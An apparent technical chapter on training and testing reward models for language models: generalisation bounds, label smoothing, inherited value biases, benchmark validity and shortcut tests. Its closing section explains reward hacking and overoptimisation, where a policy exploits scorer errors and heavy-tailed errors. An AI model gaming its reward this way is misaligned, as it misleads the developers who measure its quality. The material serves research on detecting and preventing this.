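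They assume a fixed list of possible answers, each compared often enough with the others, and judges who follow Bradley–Terry, Thurstone's model or something similar. The true score can be any smooth function of d inputs. The smoothness β is roughly the number of times one can differentiate the function before it becomes irregular. The bound concerns regret, which is the true quality a team loses, on average, by picking the answer with the highest fitted score instead of the best answer. With N comparisons, and ignoring logarithmic factors, it shrinks in proportion to

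N^(−β / ((d + 2β)(3 − 2α)))

The number α, between 0 and 1, measures how clear the judges' preferences are. For any t below a half, the condition limits the share of prompts on which the best answer's chance of beating a given rival is no more than 50% plus t. That share can be at most

c × t^(α/(1 − α))

where c is a constant. When α is 0, this allows any number of near-ties. When α is ½, the allowed share is proportional to t, and as α approaches 1, near-ties all but disappear. This helps because small errors in the scores can change which answer ranks first only where two answers are nearly tied.

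With 10 inputs and smoothness 2, the exponent is −1/(7(3 − 2α)).

| Clarity of preferences | Exponent | Data needed to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| No condition (α = 0) | −1/21 | 2,097,152 times as much |
| α = ½ | −1/14 | 16,384 times as much |
| Limit as α approaches 1 | −1/7 | 128 times as much |

The result is an upper bound on the regret, so the actual regret may be much smaller and fall much faster. In simulations by Luo and colleagues with 10 inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, networks of many sizes came close to the lowest regret observed. The widths ran from 4 to 4,096 and the depths from 3 to 13 layers. For the same number of comparisons and smoothness 2, the theorem requires a network more than a million units wide and about 48,000 layers deep.

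The theorem also concerns the network that fits the comparisons best out of all networks of the given shape. Luo and colleagues say that optimisation is beyond the scope of their study, so the bound doesn't apply to whatever network gradient descent finds.

The number of inputs affects the bound most. If the inputs were the 4,096 numbers that LLaMA 7B produces for an answer, with smoothness 2 and the clearest possible preferences, halving the bound would take 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much data. A useful guarantee for language models would require quality to depend on far fewer numbers, or to vary far more smoothly with them.

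In a second simulation, Luo and colleagues made between 10% and 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by setting the probability of each verdict to a random value between 40% and 60%. Regret on clean test data rose and became more variable. They suggest that teams may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But the simulation added noise to the labels of pairs that had been clear, whereas filtering real data removes pairs that really are close, and such pairs will still come up when the scorer is in use.

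### Overfitting to comparisons

Most pairs in reward-model data are compared only once. If each answer has its own free score, no finite gap between the two scores fits one win out of one best, and the same is true of ten wins out of ten. A scorer with twelve shared weights avoids this problem because thousands of other comparisons constrain those weights. A large network can come close to giving every answer its own score, so it can fit a judge's mistake as easily as a correct judgement.

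Suppose judges prefer A to B 73% of the time, which corresponds to a true score gap of 1. The table shows the average loss on new verdicts about this pair for several fitted gaps.

| Fitted gap (A minus B) | Average loss on new verdicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.35 |
| −5 | 3.66 |

A gap of 5 has the right sign but gives a higher loss than a gap of 0. If the one training label was a mistake, the fitted gap is negative and the loss is much higher.

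In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) analyse an example with three items, A, B and C, whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare A with B about 1,000 times and A with C about once. If A and C are compared exactly once, C wins with probability 0.27. The best fit then puts C infinitely far above A. The authors prove that, with probability at least 0.09, the loss on new comparisons exceeds the lowest possible loss by an arbitrarily large amount. This probability is below 0.27 because the number of comparisons with C is random and equals one only about 37% of the time.

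The same example helps explain why one pass through the data often works well. Suppose A beats B 731 times out of 1,000 and loses its only comparison with C. After one full-batch step from equal scores, each item's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which is 461 for A, −462 for B and 1 for C. A correctly ranks first, because C's lucky win is a single comparison and moves the scores very little. With further training, C would eventually overtake A.

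A single step leaves the gaps far from their true sizes, though. Zhu and colleagues' method therefore allows more passes but softens the labels along the way. Each label starts at 1 for the answer that the judge chose. After each pass, the program replaces it with a mixture of the old label and the scorer's own forecast:

new label = (1 − β) × old label + β × forecast

Zhu and colleagues set the mixing rate β to 0.7 for neural networks. If the scorer gives the chosen answer a 60% chance after the first pass, the label falls from 1 to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. The best score gap for that pair is then ln(0.72/0.28) ≈ 0.94 instead of infinity. If the data contain many similar pairs, the scores move quickly and settle near the right gap before the labels have changed much. The label of an unusual pair drifts towards 0.5 before the scores have moved far.

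They tested this on reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion weights, using a fully trained reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. With ordinary training, the loss on test data began to rise after one or two passes through the training data, but with softened labels it kept falling until training converged.

One reason for caution is that the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model, so all its errors were random. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute to overfitting, and softening labels towards the scorer's own forecasts cannot remove a bias that the scorer has already learned. A second reason is that the method would erase what it had learned if run for long enough. Their analysis shows that the equations for a single pair have just one resting point, at which the gap is zero and the label is a half,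 so the stopping time still matters. In the experiments, they returned after each pass to the version of the scorer that had done best on validation data.

The pessimistic score, which protected a linear scorer against rarely compared items, is hard to extend to a deep scorer because it relies on a cap on the scores and an exact allowance for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues note that a neural network's scores may have no cap and that calculating the allowance can be difficult and require a lot of computing power. Teams can use the disagreement among several separately trained scorers as a rough substitute for the allowance.

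### What a scorer inherits from its language model

When the comparisons don't determine a score, the score a deep scorer gives depends on its starting weights. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that the starting weights affect which values reward models score highly.

In a 2025 study, Christian and colleagues had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The same developer had trained two of the models on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while the Llama model gave its highest to variants of "Freedom".

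The 2026 study covered ten reward models that ranked highly on the RewardBench benchmark, four built on Gemma and six on Llama. It used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It took words from a dictionary that psychologists had validated for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), and communion covers relationships (such as "love" and "family").

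When the question was about the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually call small to medium. The ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama models.

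A second dictionary, of moral terms, also separated the two groups. Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma models did so for words about care, loyalty and sanctity. The results for the worst thing were less clear with this dictionary. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, each group ranked the same words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, so part of the difference may be a tendency to rank certain words higher regardless of the question.

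These ten models differ in size as well as origin. Three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion weights, while none of the Llama models has more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They found it in the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words, both before and after chat training. They then compared each of three Gemma 2 chat models with each of seven Llama 3 chat models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion weights. In all 21 pairs, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love", and the difference mostly grew with model size.

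They also trained their own reward models, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, on the same comparisons with identical settings. Each run made two passes over the data with the Bradley–Terry loss and LoRA. One pair of models used about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Others used 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate dataset, Unified Feedback.

Training on the Skywork comparisons narrowed the difference between the two models over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 steps. The Gemma model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice", and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words such as "families". The rankings then levelled off before the difference had closed.

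The difference between the Gemma and Llama models shrank with more data and had largely gone at around 100,000 comparisons. The source of the comparisons mattered little. This suggests that the inheritance is strongest where judges have supplied little evidence. Ordinary preference data, for example, probably contain few one-word answers to questions about the greatest thing ever. A linear scorer similarly keeps its starting weights in directions that the items never test.

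There were two exceptions. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma did, and it still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. Reward models that Rui Yang and colleagues built on Gemma and Llama in 2024 still differed strikingly after more than 630,000. Yang's method keeps the language model's word-predicting layer and penalises changes that would harm its ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. Christian and colleagues say it would take more targeted experiments to separate the two explanations.

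The starting weights may not fully explain the difference. Gemma and Llama also have different architectures, and even two linear scorers can give different scores if they use different features. Whatever the cause, the choice of base model matters, because two reward models can fit the same judgements and still give high scores to different things. An accuracy test would not reveal this difference, because neither "Love" nor "Freedom" is a mistake.

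### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Linear scorer | Deep scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the lowest loss | Gradient descent approaches it if the step size is small enough | Not guaranteed in general; proven for very wide networks under strict conditions |
| Safe step size | For squared error, a team can compute the limit from the items | The limit changes as the weights move, so teams find one by trial |
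| Choice among equally good fits | Smallest norm from a zero start for squared error; maximum margin for separable comparisons | Depends on the starting weights, and so on the language model |
| Meaning of the best fit to ratings | Closest linear approximation to the average rating | Closest approximation that the network can express |
| Finite gaps from comparisons | Yes, unless some change in the weights widens a winner's lead without narrowing another | Usually not, if the network can fit every label; teams stop early, add a penalty or soften the labels |
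| Data needed to halve the error bound | 4 times as much, for the error in score gaps | For regret with 10 inputs and smoothness 2, from 128 to about 2 million times as much, and only for the exact best fit |
| Allowance for uncertain items | Exact formula, if the scores have a cap | No practical exact formula; disagreement among several scorers is a rough substitute |
| Error rate measured on 1,000 held-out comparisons | Within 4.3 points of the true rate, with 95% probability | The same |

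## Testing a scorer before it is used

A held-out test is the natural first step. It measures how often the scorer ranks two answers in the same order as the judge did. Further tests check whether the score gaps are the right size, whether the scorer relies on irrelevant traits such as length, and whether a policy can learn from it.

### Held-out accuracy

The test pairs should come from prompts that are not in the training data. If judges rank nine answers to one prompt and a team splits the 36 resulting comparisons at random, most of the test answers will also be in the training data.

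A scorer's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy it could reach, which is limited by how much the judges disagree. If judges agree 73% of the time, that maximum lies somewhere between 73% and 84%, so a scorer with 70% accuracy could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points below it. Collecting several labels for some test pairs narrows this range by showing how many of those pairs are clear-cut.

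Noisy labels can also make very different scorers look alike. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as judges on PPE-Preference, a benchmark labelled by human preference. The models' accuracy ranged only from 60.4% for a model with 4 billion weights to 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On pairs from *RewardBench 2*, whose wrong answers usually contain a definite fault, accuracy ranged from 82.7% to 93.4%. The two benchmarks use different prompts, so label noise may not explain the whole difference.

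A simple rule gives a baseline for judging a more complex scorer. The linear scorer fitted to PRISM ordered 65.8% of held-out pairs correctly, so a deep scorer that reached 67% on those pairs would have added little.

To compare two scorers, a team should run both on the same pairs and look at the ones where they differ. Suppose they differ on 100 of 1,000 pairs, and scorer A is right on 60 of these and scorer B on the other 40. A's accuracy across all 1,000 pairs is then 2 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 1 point, which is borderline evidence that A is better.

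Misordering two nearly equal answers lowers accuracy by as much as preferring a dangerous answer to a safe one. Reading the errors, starting with those where the score gap was largest, helps to tell these cases apart.

### Calibration

The Bradley–Terry model converts the gap between two answers' scores into a probability that judges will prefer the higher-scoring answer. If that probability is 80%, judges should prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 80% of such pairs. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 held-out pairs, grouped by predicted probability.

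| Average forecast for the favourite | Pairs | Judges chose the favourite | Forecast after halving every gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 200 | 52% | 53% |
| 65% | 200 | 58% | 58% |
| 75% | 200 | 65% | 63% |
| 85% | 200 | 72% | 70% |
| 95% | 200 | 80% | 81% |

This scorer is overconfident. With 200 pairs in each row, chance alone can shift the observed share by 6 or 7 points, but the shortfall reaches 15 points in the last row. Long training often causes overconfidence.

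Halving every gap nearly fixes the forecasts. An 85% forecast corresponds to a gap of 1.73, and half that gap gives a forecast of 70%. The order of the answers does not change, so accuracy stays at 65.4%. The team should choose the divisor on validation pairs and check it on test pairs.

A well-calibrated scorer can still be useless. A scorer that gives every answer the same score forecasts 50% for every pair, which is perfectly calibrated if the answers appear in random order. A scorer that is too confident about long answers and too cautious about short ones can also look calibrated overall because the errors cancel, so it helps to repeat the table for different types of item. A team that only wants to pick the best of several answers can skip the calibration test.

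### How RewardBench 2 works

A team's held-out pairs usually resemble its training data, so public benchmarks offer a less familiar test. *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In every domain except Ties, each prompt comes with one right answer and three wrong ones, and the scorer must give the right answer the highest score. Random guessing would therefore be right 25% of the time.

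| Domain | Prompts | How the team identified right answers | Top-ranked scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Two language models agreed | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program checked a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3 |
| Maths | 183 | A majority of model answers agreed, and people checked every item | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | A language model applied rubrics, and people checked every item | 96.7 |
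| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers responded to an altered prompt | 98.4 |
| Ties | 102 | People wrote and checked the items with help from AI | 81.2 |

In the precise-instructions domain, all four answers come from the same model, so differences in general quality don't decide the result. The Ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A scorer does well there if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong exceeds the spread among the right answers. Ties is the only domain where the size of the gaps between scores matters.

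The overall score is a plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The score of 66.3 for precise instructions is based on only 160 prompts, so it is uncertain by about 7 points either way.

The last column shows Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which has the highest average in the paper, 84.1. The results table seems to include newer models added since the benchmark's release. The introduction still puts leading models below 40% on precise instructions and below 70% on maths, but Gemini 2.5 Pro now has 89.8 on maths.

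Scores are much higher on versions with two answers per prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro averages 79.5 with the original format and 90.1 on the pairs that Lai and colleagues used, so scores from the two formats are not comparable.

*RewardBench 2* also trained 120 reward models. On maths, the best one built on Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 71.6, while one built on Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights scored 69.9. A low score in one domain may therefore come from the base model rather than from the comparisons used to train the scorer.

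Reward models can inherit values from their base model, and *RewardBench 2* shows that they also slightly favour its writing. The team had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each group ranked answers from its own base model or that model's family higher than the other groups did. This held when the team compared reward models trained on the same data. A benchmark whose right answers came mostly from one model would therefore favour scorers built on that model, which is one reason to use answers from many models.

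### What a benchmark score predicts

The same team tested whether a scorer's average on *RewardBench 2* predicts its results in best-of-N sampling. A language model wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing benchmarks, and each of 113 scorers picked one answer per prompt. The scorers' averages correlated at 0.87 with the quality of their picks. The team chose a fairly weak language model because stronger ones too often got all 16 answers right, so it didn't matter which one a scorer picked. The correlation may therefore be lower for the models that developers most want to improve.

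Benchmark scores predicted reinforcement learning results much less well. The team used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with each of 17 scorers. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before this training.

| Scorers | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on prompts like the policy's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
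| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

A very low benchmark score predicted a poor result. But among the nine scorers in the first row, a 19-point difference in benchmark score made almost no difference to the policy. The three scorers built on Llama had the highest benchmark scores and picked best from 16 answers, yet the policies trained with them barely improved. The team recommends using a high-scoring model's training recipe on the policy's own base model instead of downloading that model. With only three such scorers and one policy, the size of the effect is uncertain.

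A test seems to predict a scorer's performance better when its items resemble the scorer's intended task. *ToolRM* (2025) reports an average correlation of 0.84 between accuracy on a test of software tool calls and best-of-32 results on similar tasks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies with 17 scorers and found that a cultural benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for a general multilingual one. In counselling dialogues, *PRMB* (2026) found that its own specialised test had a rank correlation of 0.70 with best-of-N results, compared with 0.63 for *RewardBench 2*, but this difference is too small to mean much.

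Even a specialised test can be a poor predictor of how scorers perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether scorers respect individual preferences. Its ranking of scorers correlated at only 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-N sampling and 0.37 with their ranking after PPO. Most of these teams were validating their own benchmarks, which is another reason for caution.

### Tests for shortcuts

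A scorer can do well on ordinary pairs by relying on a trait that merely tends to accompany good answers. To detect this, researchers compare the scores it gives to two answers that differ, as far as possible, only in that trait.

Such pairs are hard to make. If a language model rewrites an answer to make it longer, it may also change the tone or fix the grammar, and the scorer may be responding to those changes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore used GPT-4o to rewrite each answer twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it from that rewrite. The study compared the two rewrites and ignored the original, so that side effects of rewriting would be similar in both answers.

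They did this for 100 questions per trait and tested four reward models, all trained on the Skywork comparisons. Three people judged each pair. The table shows how often the reward models and the majority of the human judges chose the answer with more of the trait.

| Trait | Scorers | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | 89.5% | About the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
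| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower |
| Flattery | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% |

The right comparison for a scorer's rate is the human rate, not 50%. The scorers chose structured answers 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often. Jargon is a bigger problem, because the scorers chose it less than half the time but people chose it far less often still. Language models used as judges had a different weakness, choosing the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time.

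Averaged over the five traits, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this "miscalibration", though it concerns verdicts, not probabilities. Some of the conflict comes from noise in the human votes. The paper's agreement measure counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds. It averaged 71.9% for length, so only about 16% of those votes were unanimous, fewer than the 25% expected if three people voted at random. The overall human rate of 33.7% is better evidence about length than the majority verdict on any single pair.

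The researchers then looked for the source of the shortcuts in 2,500 of the training comparisons. The structured answer won 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured, and the answer with jargon won 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. On the rewritten pairs, the traits had an average correlation of +0.36 with the scorers' choices and −0.12 with people's. The scorers seem to have turned slight tendencies in the data into strong preferences, although a correlation can't rule out other sources, such as the base model.

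The repair adds comparisons to the training data. It took pairs in which neither answer had the trait, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the scorer to keep preferring the winner. With 500 to 1,000 examples per trait, the scorers disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time on average, down from 39.4%, and the average difference between the scorers' rates and people's rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points.

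| Trait | Change in conflict, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

The improvement is clear only for vagueness and jargon. The losing answer has the trait in every new comparison, so training can push the scorer below the human rate if it started at or below that rate, as it did for structure and flattery. A team should measure the human rate before deciding that a preference needs correcting.

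Scores on the original RewardBench hardly changed after the repair. This means that the repair did little harm to general accuracy, but also that the benchmark would not have revealed the shortcuts.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Researchers can also test the reasons a generative reward model writes for its choices. Lai and colleagues give the example of a person who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a list of suggestions, and the other is clinical and tells the person to practise more. The model correctly picks the sympathetic answer, but its written reason is that bullet points are easier to scan. It might choose wrongly if the clinical answer had the bullet points.

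Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write reference reasons for each verdict and check whether a scorer's reasons matched them. They compared two generative reward models whose accuracy was almost equal.

| Test | RRM-32B accuracy | Qwen3-14B accuracy | RRM-32B: correct verdicts with wrong reasons | Qwen3-14B: correct verdicts with wrong reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
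| *RewardBench 2* pairs | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The same policy was trained in two runs, one with Qwen3-14B as the scorer and the other with RRM-32B. The score rose in both runs, but the policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B and got much worse with RRM-32B.

Training a scorer on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. After such training, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts that had wrong reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. When Lai and colleagues rewarded only correct verdicts with matching reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and that share fell to 29.2%.

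Two scorers are too few to establish that wrong reasons caused the bad outcome. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied the reference reasons and judged the matches, which may partly explain why it had the best results. And a model's written reasons may not be what determined its verdict. Changing the trait and seeing whether the verdict changes would give more direct evidence.

### When a perfect ranking teaches slowly

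An accurate scorer can also teach slowly, as Razin and colleagues proved, because of the way a policy learns. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning, each answer has its own adjustable weight, which determines how likely the policy is to write it. A small training step changes that weight in proportion to

chance of writing the answer × (its score − the average score)

Suppose the true order of four answers, from best to worst, is C, A, B, D. The policy writes A and B half the time each and almost never writes C or D. A scorer that gives 1 to C, 0.51 to A, 0.49 to B and 0 to D ranks all four correctly. The policy's average score is 0.5, so A's weight changes in proportion to its probability times its margin over the average, which is 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005.

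Another scorer gives D a score of 1, A 0.9, B 0.1 and C 0. Of the six pairs, it ranks only A and B correctly. But A's weight now changes in proportion to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the policy at first moves from B to A 40 times as fast. Over a long run the wrong scores would matter, because the policy could eventually start producing D.

Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, the variance of the scores over answers the policy is likely to write. They prove that the time needed to raise true quality by a fixed amount has a lower bound proportional to variance^(−1/3). Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this bound, however accurate the scorer is. Multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance without adding information, so they put all scorers on a common scale before comparing them.

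In their main experiment, they trained a policy with 2.8 billion weights and used a fixed reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold scorer in place of human judgement. They trained five scorers on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a version of the gold scorer that kept every ranking but shrank the gaps between scores. The table shows two of the trained scorers and both versions of the gold scorer.

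| Scorer | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scorer | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold scorer with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scorer raised true quality much more slowly than less accurate scorers did. A learned scorer worked better than the gold scorer for the first couple of passes through the prompts. Scorers that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's own answers were poor for training the policy.

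After one pass, the gain in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the squeezed scorer, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow. They note that accuracy often relates differently to results in other sets of scorers.

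High variance is not enough either. In a second experiment with public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for true quality to rise as much. The best scorer differed from policy to policy, so no single ranking of scorers can suit every policy. Low variance does no harm in best-of-N sampling because the method uses only the order of the scores.

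### Follow-up work on variance and errors

Other researchers have used variance to choose training prompts. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, in a basic form of reinforcement learning, the expected improvement from a prompt has a lower bound proportional to its reward variance. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes methods that drop prompts that the policy nearly always passes or fails. *ReDit* (2025) instead adds random noise to the rewards to raise their variance. The noise carries no information about which answer is better, and Razin and colleagues' lower bound does not imply that every increase in variance will help.

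*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) refines the same Princeton group's variance result, showing that the effect of a wrong score depends on which answer receives it. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes has little effect for some time. Giving a bad answer the wrong score is usually harmless if that score stays below the average.

Some scoring errors help a policy improve. Suppose a policy writes a mediocre answer worth 0.5 in 30% of cases, an excellent answer worth 1 in 1%, and answers worth 0 the rest of the time. The average is 0.16. With correct scores, the mediocre answer's weight grows in proportion to 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the excellent answer's in proportion to 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. The policy therefore drifts towards the mediocre answer, and Shang and colleagues prove that it can stay near such an answer for an arbitrarily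 long time. If the scorer wrongly gives the mediocre answer 0, the average drops to 0.01, so the mediocre answer's weight shrinks slightly and the excellent answer's grows a little faster.

The proofs assume a simplified policy, a single prompt and exact gradients. The researchers also developed versions of accuracy that account for how much each ranking error harms training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the trained policy's quality better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

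A team can test a scorer before using it by having the policy write several answers to each training prompt and scoring them. The team can measure the variance of those scores without human labels. If people then judge a few hundred pairs of these answers, the team can also measure the scorer's accuracy on the kind of answers it will score during training.

### From symptom to next test

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
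|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much lower on held-out pairs than on training pairs | The scorer has memorised comparisons | Track held-out loss during training and stop earlier |
| Held-out accuracy is low but close to the rate at which judges agree | Noisy or divided judges set a low ceiling | Collect several labels per test pair and see which pairs are clear |
| Judges agree less often than the scorer forecasts | The score gaps are too wide | Choose a divisor on validation pairs, then check each type of item separately |
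| One benchmark domain lags behind the rest | The base model is weak there, or the data contain few such comparisons | Train on the same comparisons from another base model |
| The scorer chooses long or jargon-filled answers more often than people do | The trait accompanied winning answers in the training data | Test twice-rewritten pairs, and count the trait among winners and losers |
| Verdicts are right but the written reasons are irrelevant | Training rewarded verdicts alone | Move the irrelevant trait to the other answer and see whether the verdict changes |
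| The scorer favours one model's answers | The scorer and that model share a base | Compare its rankings with those of scorers built on other models |
| The benchmark score is high but the policy barely improves | The scorer separates the policy's answers too little, or ranks them badly | Measure variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers |
| The score rises during training but the answers look no better | The policy is exploiting the scorer's errors | Have people compare new answers with those from before training |

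## Using the scorer as a target for optimisation

Tests on a fixed set of answers measure a scorer's average error. When the score becomes a target, the errors that matter are those on the highest-scoring answers, and these are mostly overestimates. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the scorer overrates it, so a search for high scores finds both kinds. Overoptimisation means pushing the score so far that true quality stops improving or gets worse. Many researchers call the broader problem reward hacking.

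### Best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Best-of-N sampling generates N answers for every reply and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead makes the policy more likely to write high-scoring answers, so a single answer is enough. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the KL divergence from the starting policy, as in the derivation of DPO.

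The KL divergence is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers the new policy writes. If the old policy wrote each of two answers half the time and the new one writes them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. When the KL penalty has weight β, the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimisation.

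This multiplication favours an overrated answer as much as a good one. Suppose a policy writes a good answer (true quality 1) 50% of the time, a mediocre one (quality 0) 49.9% of the time, and a garbled one (quality −1) 0.1% of the time. The scorer scores the first two correctly but gives the garbled answer a 4.

| β | KL divergence | Garbled answers | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
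| No optimisation | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 2.9% | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 2.38 | 41.5% | 2.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 6.87 | 99.7% | 3.99 | −0.99 |

The score rises with each row of the table, while true quality rises at first and then collapses. A held-out test would probably miss the problem, since a sample of 1,000 answers contains about one garbled answer. Best-of-N shows the same pattern. It picks a garbled answer for 1.6% of prompts with 16 draws and for 63% with 1,000 draws.

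### Normal errors never reverse the gain

Some scoring errors do less damage than this. If the true quality of a policy's answers follows a normal distribution, the best of 16 random answers is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. A perfect scorer would always give that answer the highest score.

If the score and true quality are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 draws gives an expected gain in true quality of 1.06 standard deviations, which is 0.6 times the expected gain in score. The KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the original distribution is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or slightly less if answers can tie, which gives 1.84 nats for 16 draws.

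| Draws | KL divergence | Gain with a perfect scorer | Gain with a correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 1.94 |

The imperfect scorer also overstates the quality of the answers it selects. If its score is true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.6 between score and quality means that the error's variance is 1.78 times that of quality. The best-scoring of 16 answers then scores 2.94 above average, of which 1.06 is quality and 1.88 is error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the general rule that selection raises quality and error in proportion to their variances.

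For the KL-penalised policy, the corresponding gain is 0.6 × √(2 × KL divergence), or 1.15 at a divergence of 1.84. In both methods, further optimisation improves true quality by less and less but never reduces it. Larger errors lower the whole curve without making it turn downwards, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

### Heavy tails and dependent errors

One possible cause is a heavy-tailed distribution of errors, in which the chance of an error exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

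Suppose the chance that an answer scores above x is 1/x³. A new policy behaves like the old one 99% of the time and writes answers that score above 1,000 the other 1%. Its average score rises by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. If the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a divergence of about 112. If the policy instead writes answers that score above a million, once in 100,000 times, its average rises by the same amount and the divergence drops to 0.0003. True quality hardly changes, because the policy almost always behaves as it did before. A KL penalty therefore gives little protection in this case.

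By contrast, Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, as in the normal case.

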